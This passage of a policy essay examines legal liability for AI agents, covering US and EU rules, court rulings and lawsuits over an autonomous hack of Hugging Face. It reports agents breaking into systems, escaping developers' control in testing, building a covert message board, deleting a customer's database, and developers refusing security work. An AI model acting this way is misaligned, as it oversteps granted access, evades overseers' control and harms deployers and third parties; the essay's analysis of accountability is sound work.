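US law already lets prosecutors charge a customer who uses an agent to attack strangers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computer systems. The order puts less pressure on companies. It sets up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

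Cloud providers nearly had to verify their foreign customers. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify, assess and track these customers. The proposal would also have let the department restrict dealings with foreign people or places that it linked to cyber abuse of American cloud services.

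The digital rights group CDT objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand proof of status from Americans too, to tell them apart from foreign customers. Providers would also have to keep foreign customers' payment details and a record of each visit for long periods. The think tank ITIF complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not shown why it needed the rule or how the rule would work.

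*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version or formal withdrawal appears to have followed. The rule would have made it harder for foreign attackers to open accounts in false names but done little against those who steal an honest customer's account.

In November 2026 the department issued a different rule, which limits remote access to advanced AI chips by companies from China and certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says chip suppliers must ask whether the relevant foreign data centres serve such companies. The licence requirement starts at a level of computing power that would take hundreds of advanced chips to reach. WilmerHale's *US Government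 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously said these export controls did not cover providing computing capacity. The rule is binding, but it doesn't require identity checks for ordinary cloud accounts, and someone needs only such an account to misuse an infrastructure agent.

The European Union has broader rules, but few were written with agents in mind. Its NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers and many essential businesses to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for makers of software and connected devices, but most of these don't apply until December 2027. Article 13 of the AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use their output properly. As Bengio and colleagues note, the article formally applies only to a defined category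 of high-risk systems, and an agent that restarts a retailer's servers probably falls outside that category.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and even if the defect comes from what the system learned after release. If the producer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a retailer that lost its order archive would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

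### What the courts have decided

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that, as of October 2026, no court had ruled on an AI agent's act in its own right, and no legal regime divided responsibility between the companies in the chain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't fully disclose how they manage risk.

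Courts have ruled on simpler systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline lost, which put responsibility on the deployer. In a US case the same year, a court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, a supplier of AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent in the legal sense. A supplier may therefore share responsibility with its customer.

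Two lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face may produce the first rulings about agents that break into computer systems. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in September 2026. The nonprofit says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating people about the incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

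California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says the state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

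California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to obey court orders about its future conduct.

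Both lawsuits concern a developer's own tests, so even if OpenAI loses, courts will still have to decide who pays when a customer's agent deletes the customer's database. PocketOS's founder said the company had contacted lawyers, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway then recovered the data, so PocketOS probably had less to sue over.

### Incentives to prevent dangers nobody has named

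A deployer that bears every loss has good reason to keep permissions narrow and backups separate, and both measures work whatever the cause of the damage. Its suppliers have less reason to look for new dangers in their products, especially since cloud contracts usually cap what the provider owes. But they may still worry about their reputations. Railway, for example, added its deletion delay after a customer complained in public, without a court order.

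*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes legal scholars' argument that companies would design safer products if they were liable for defects or had to give up unjust profits. But a supplier could protect itself from liability by removing useful functions, and a deployer that expects compensation may be less careful about its own backups. Model developers might also refuse more security work, as providers did when Hugging Face needed help, and push more customers towards open-weight models.

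Deployers may also use approval steps to shift blame onto human reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the reviewer, who may be blamed unless records show what they could see. An approval prompt could help a deployer legally even if its reviewers approve nearly everything.

Who is responsible depends largely on whether the law covers only foreseeable harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents' emergent actions make it hard to say what a manufacturer could have foreseen. If courts excuse unforeseen harm, companies may avoid looking for dangers, because a hazard analysis or a near-miss report could later prove that they knew about them.

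*Law at the Speed of AI* takes the stricter view that deployers ought to know agents can exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, because published incidents have already shown them doing so. Monroy similarly warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

These views differ partly over how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Few people would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would build a message board in a package store, but many would have predicted that agents might misuse a shared service. Holding companies responsible whenever the general type of harm was foreseeable gives them more reason to adopt general limits. It could also make them liable for almost anything an agent does, unless courts consider whether a reasonable precaution was available.

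Liability that doesn't depend on carelessness avoids only some of this argument. The EU directive generally excuses a producer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can remove that defence in some circumstances. Victims may therefore still bear the losses from a danger that nobody could have discovered.

*Law at the Speed of AI* would weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. In US negligence law, a well-known version of this test is the Hand formula, which treats a company as careless if it omits a precaution for which

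B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of a harm it would prevent and L is the loss. Suppose a deletion delay costs the retailer $1,000 a year and losing `orders-archive` would cost $2 million. The delay is worth having if the chance that it prevents such a loss is above 0.05% a year.

That chance includes deletions caused by spite, planted instructions, the model's mistakes and anything nobody has thought of, so the retailer can justify the delay without naming a specific danger. A filter against one kind of injection is worth adding only if that danger alone justifies it. But deployers can't always add a precaution themselves. PocketOS couldn't add a delay to Railway's API, but Railway could add one for all its customers at once.
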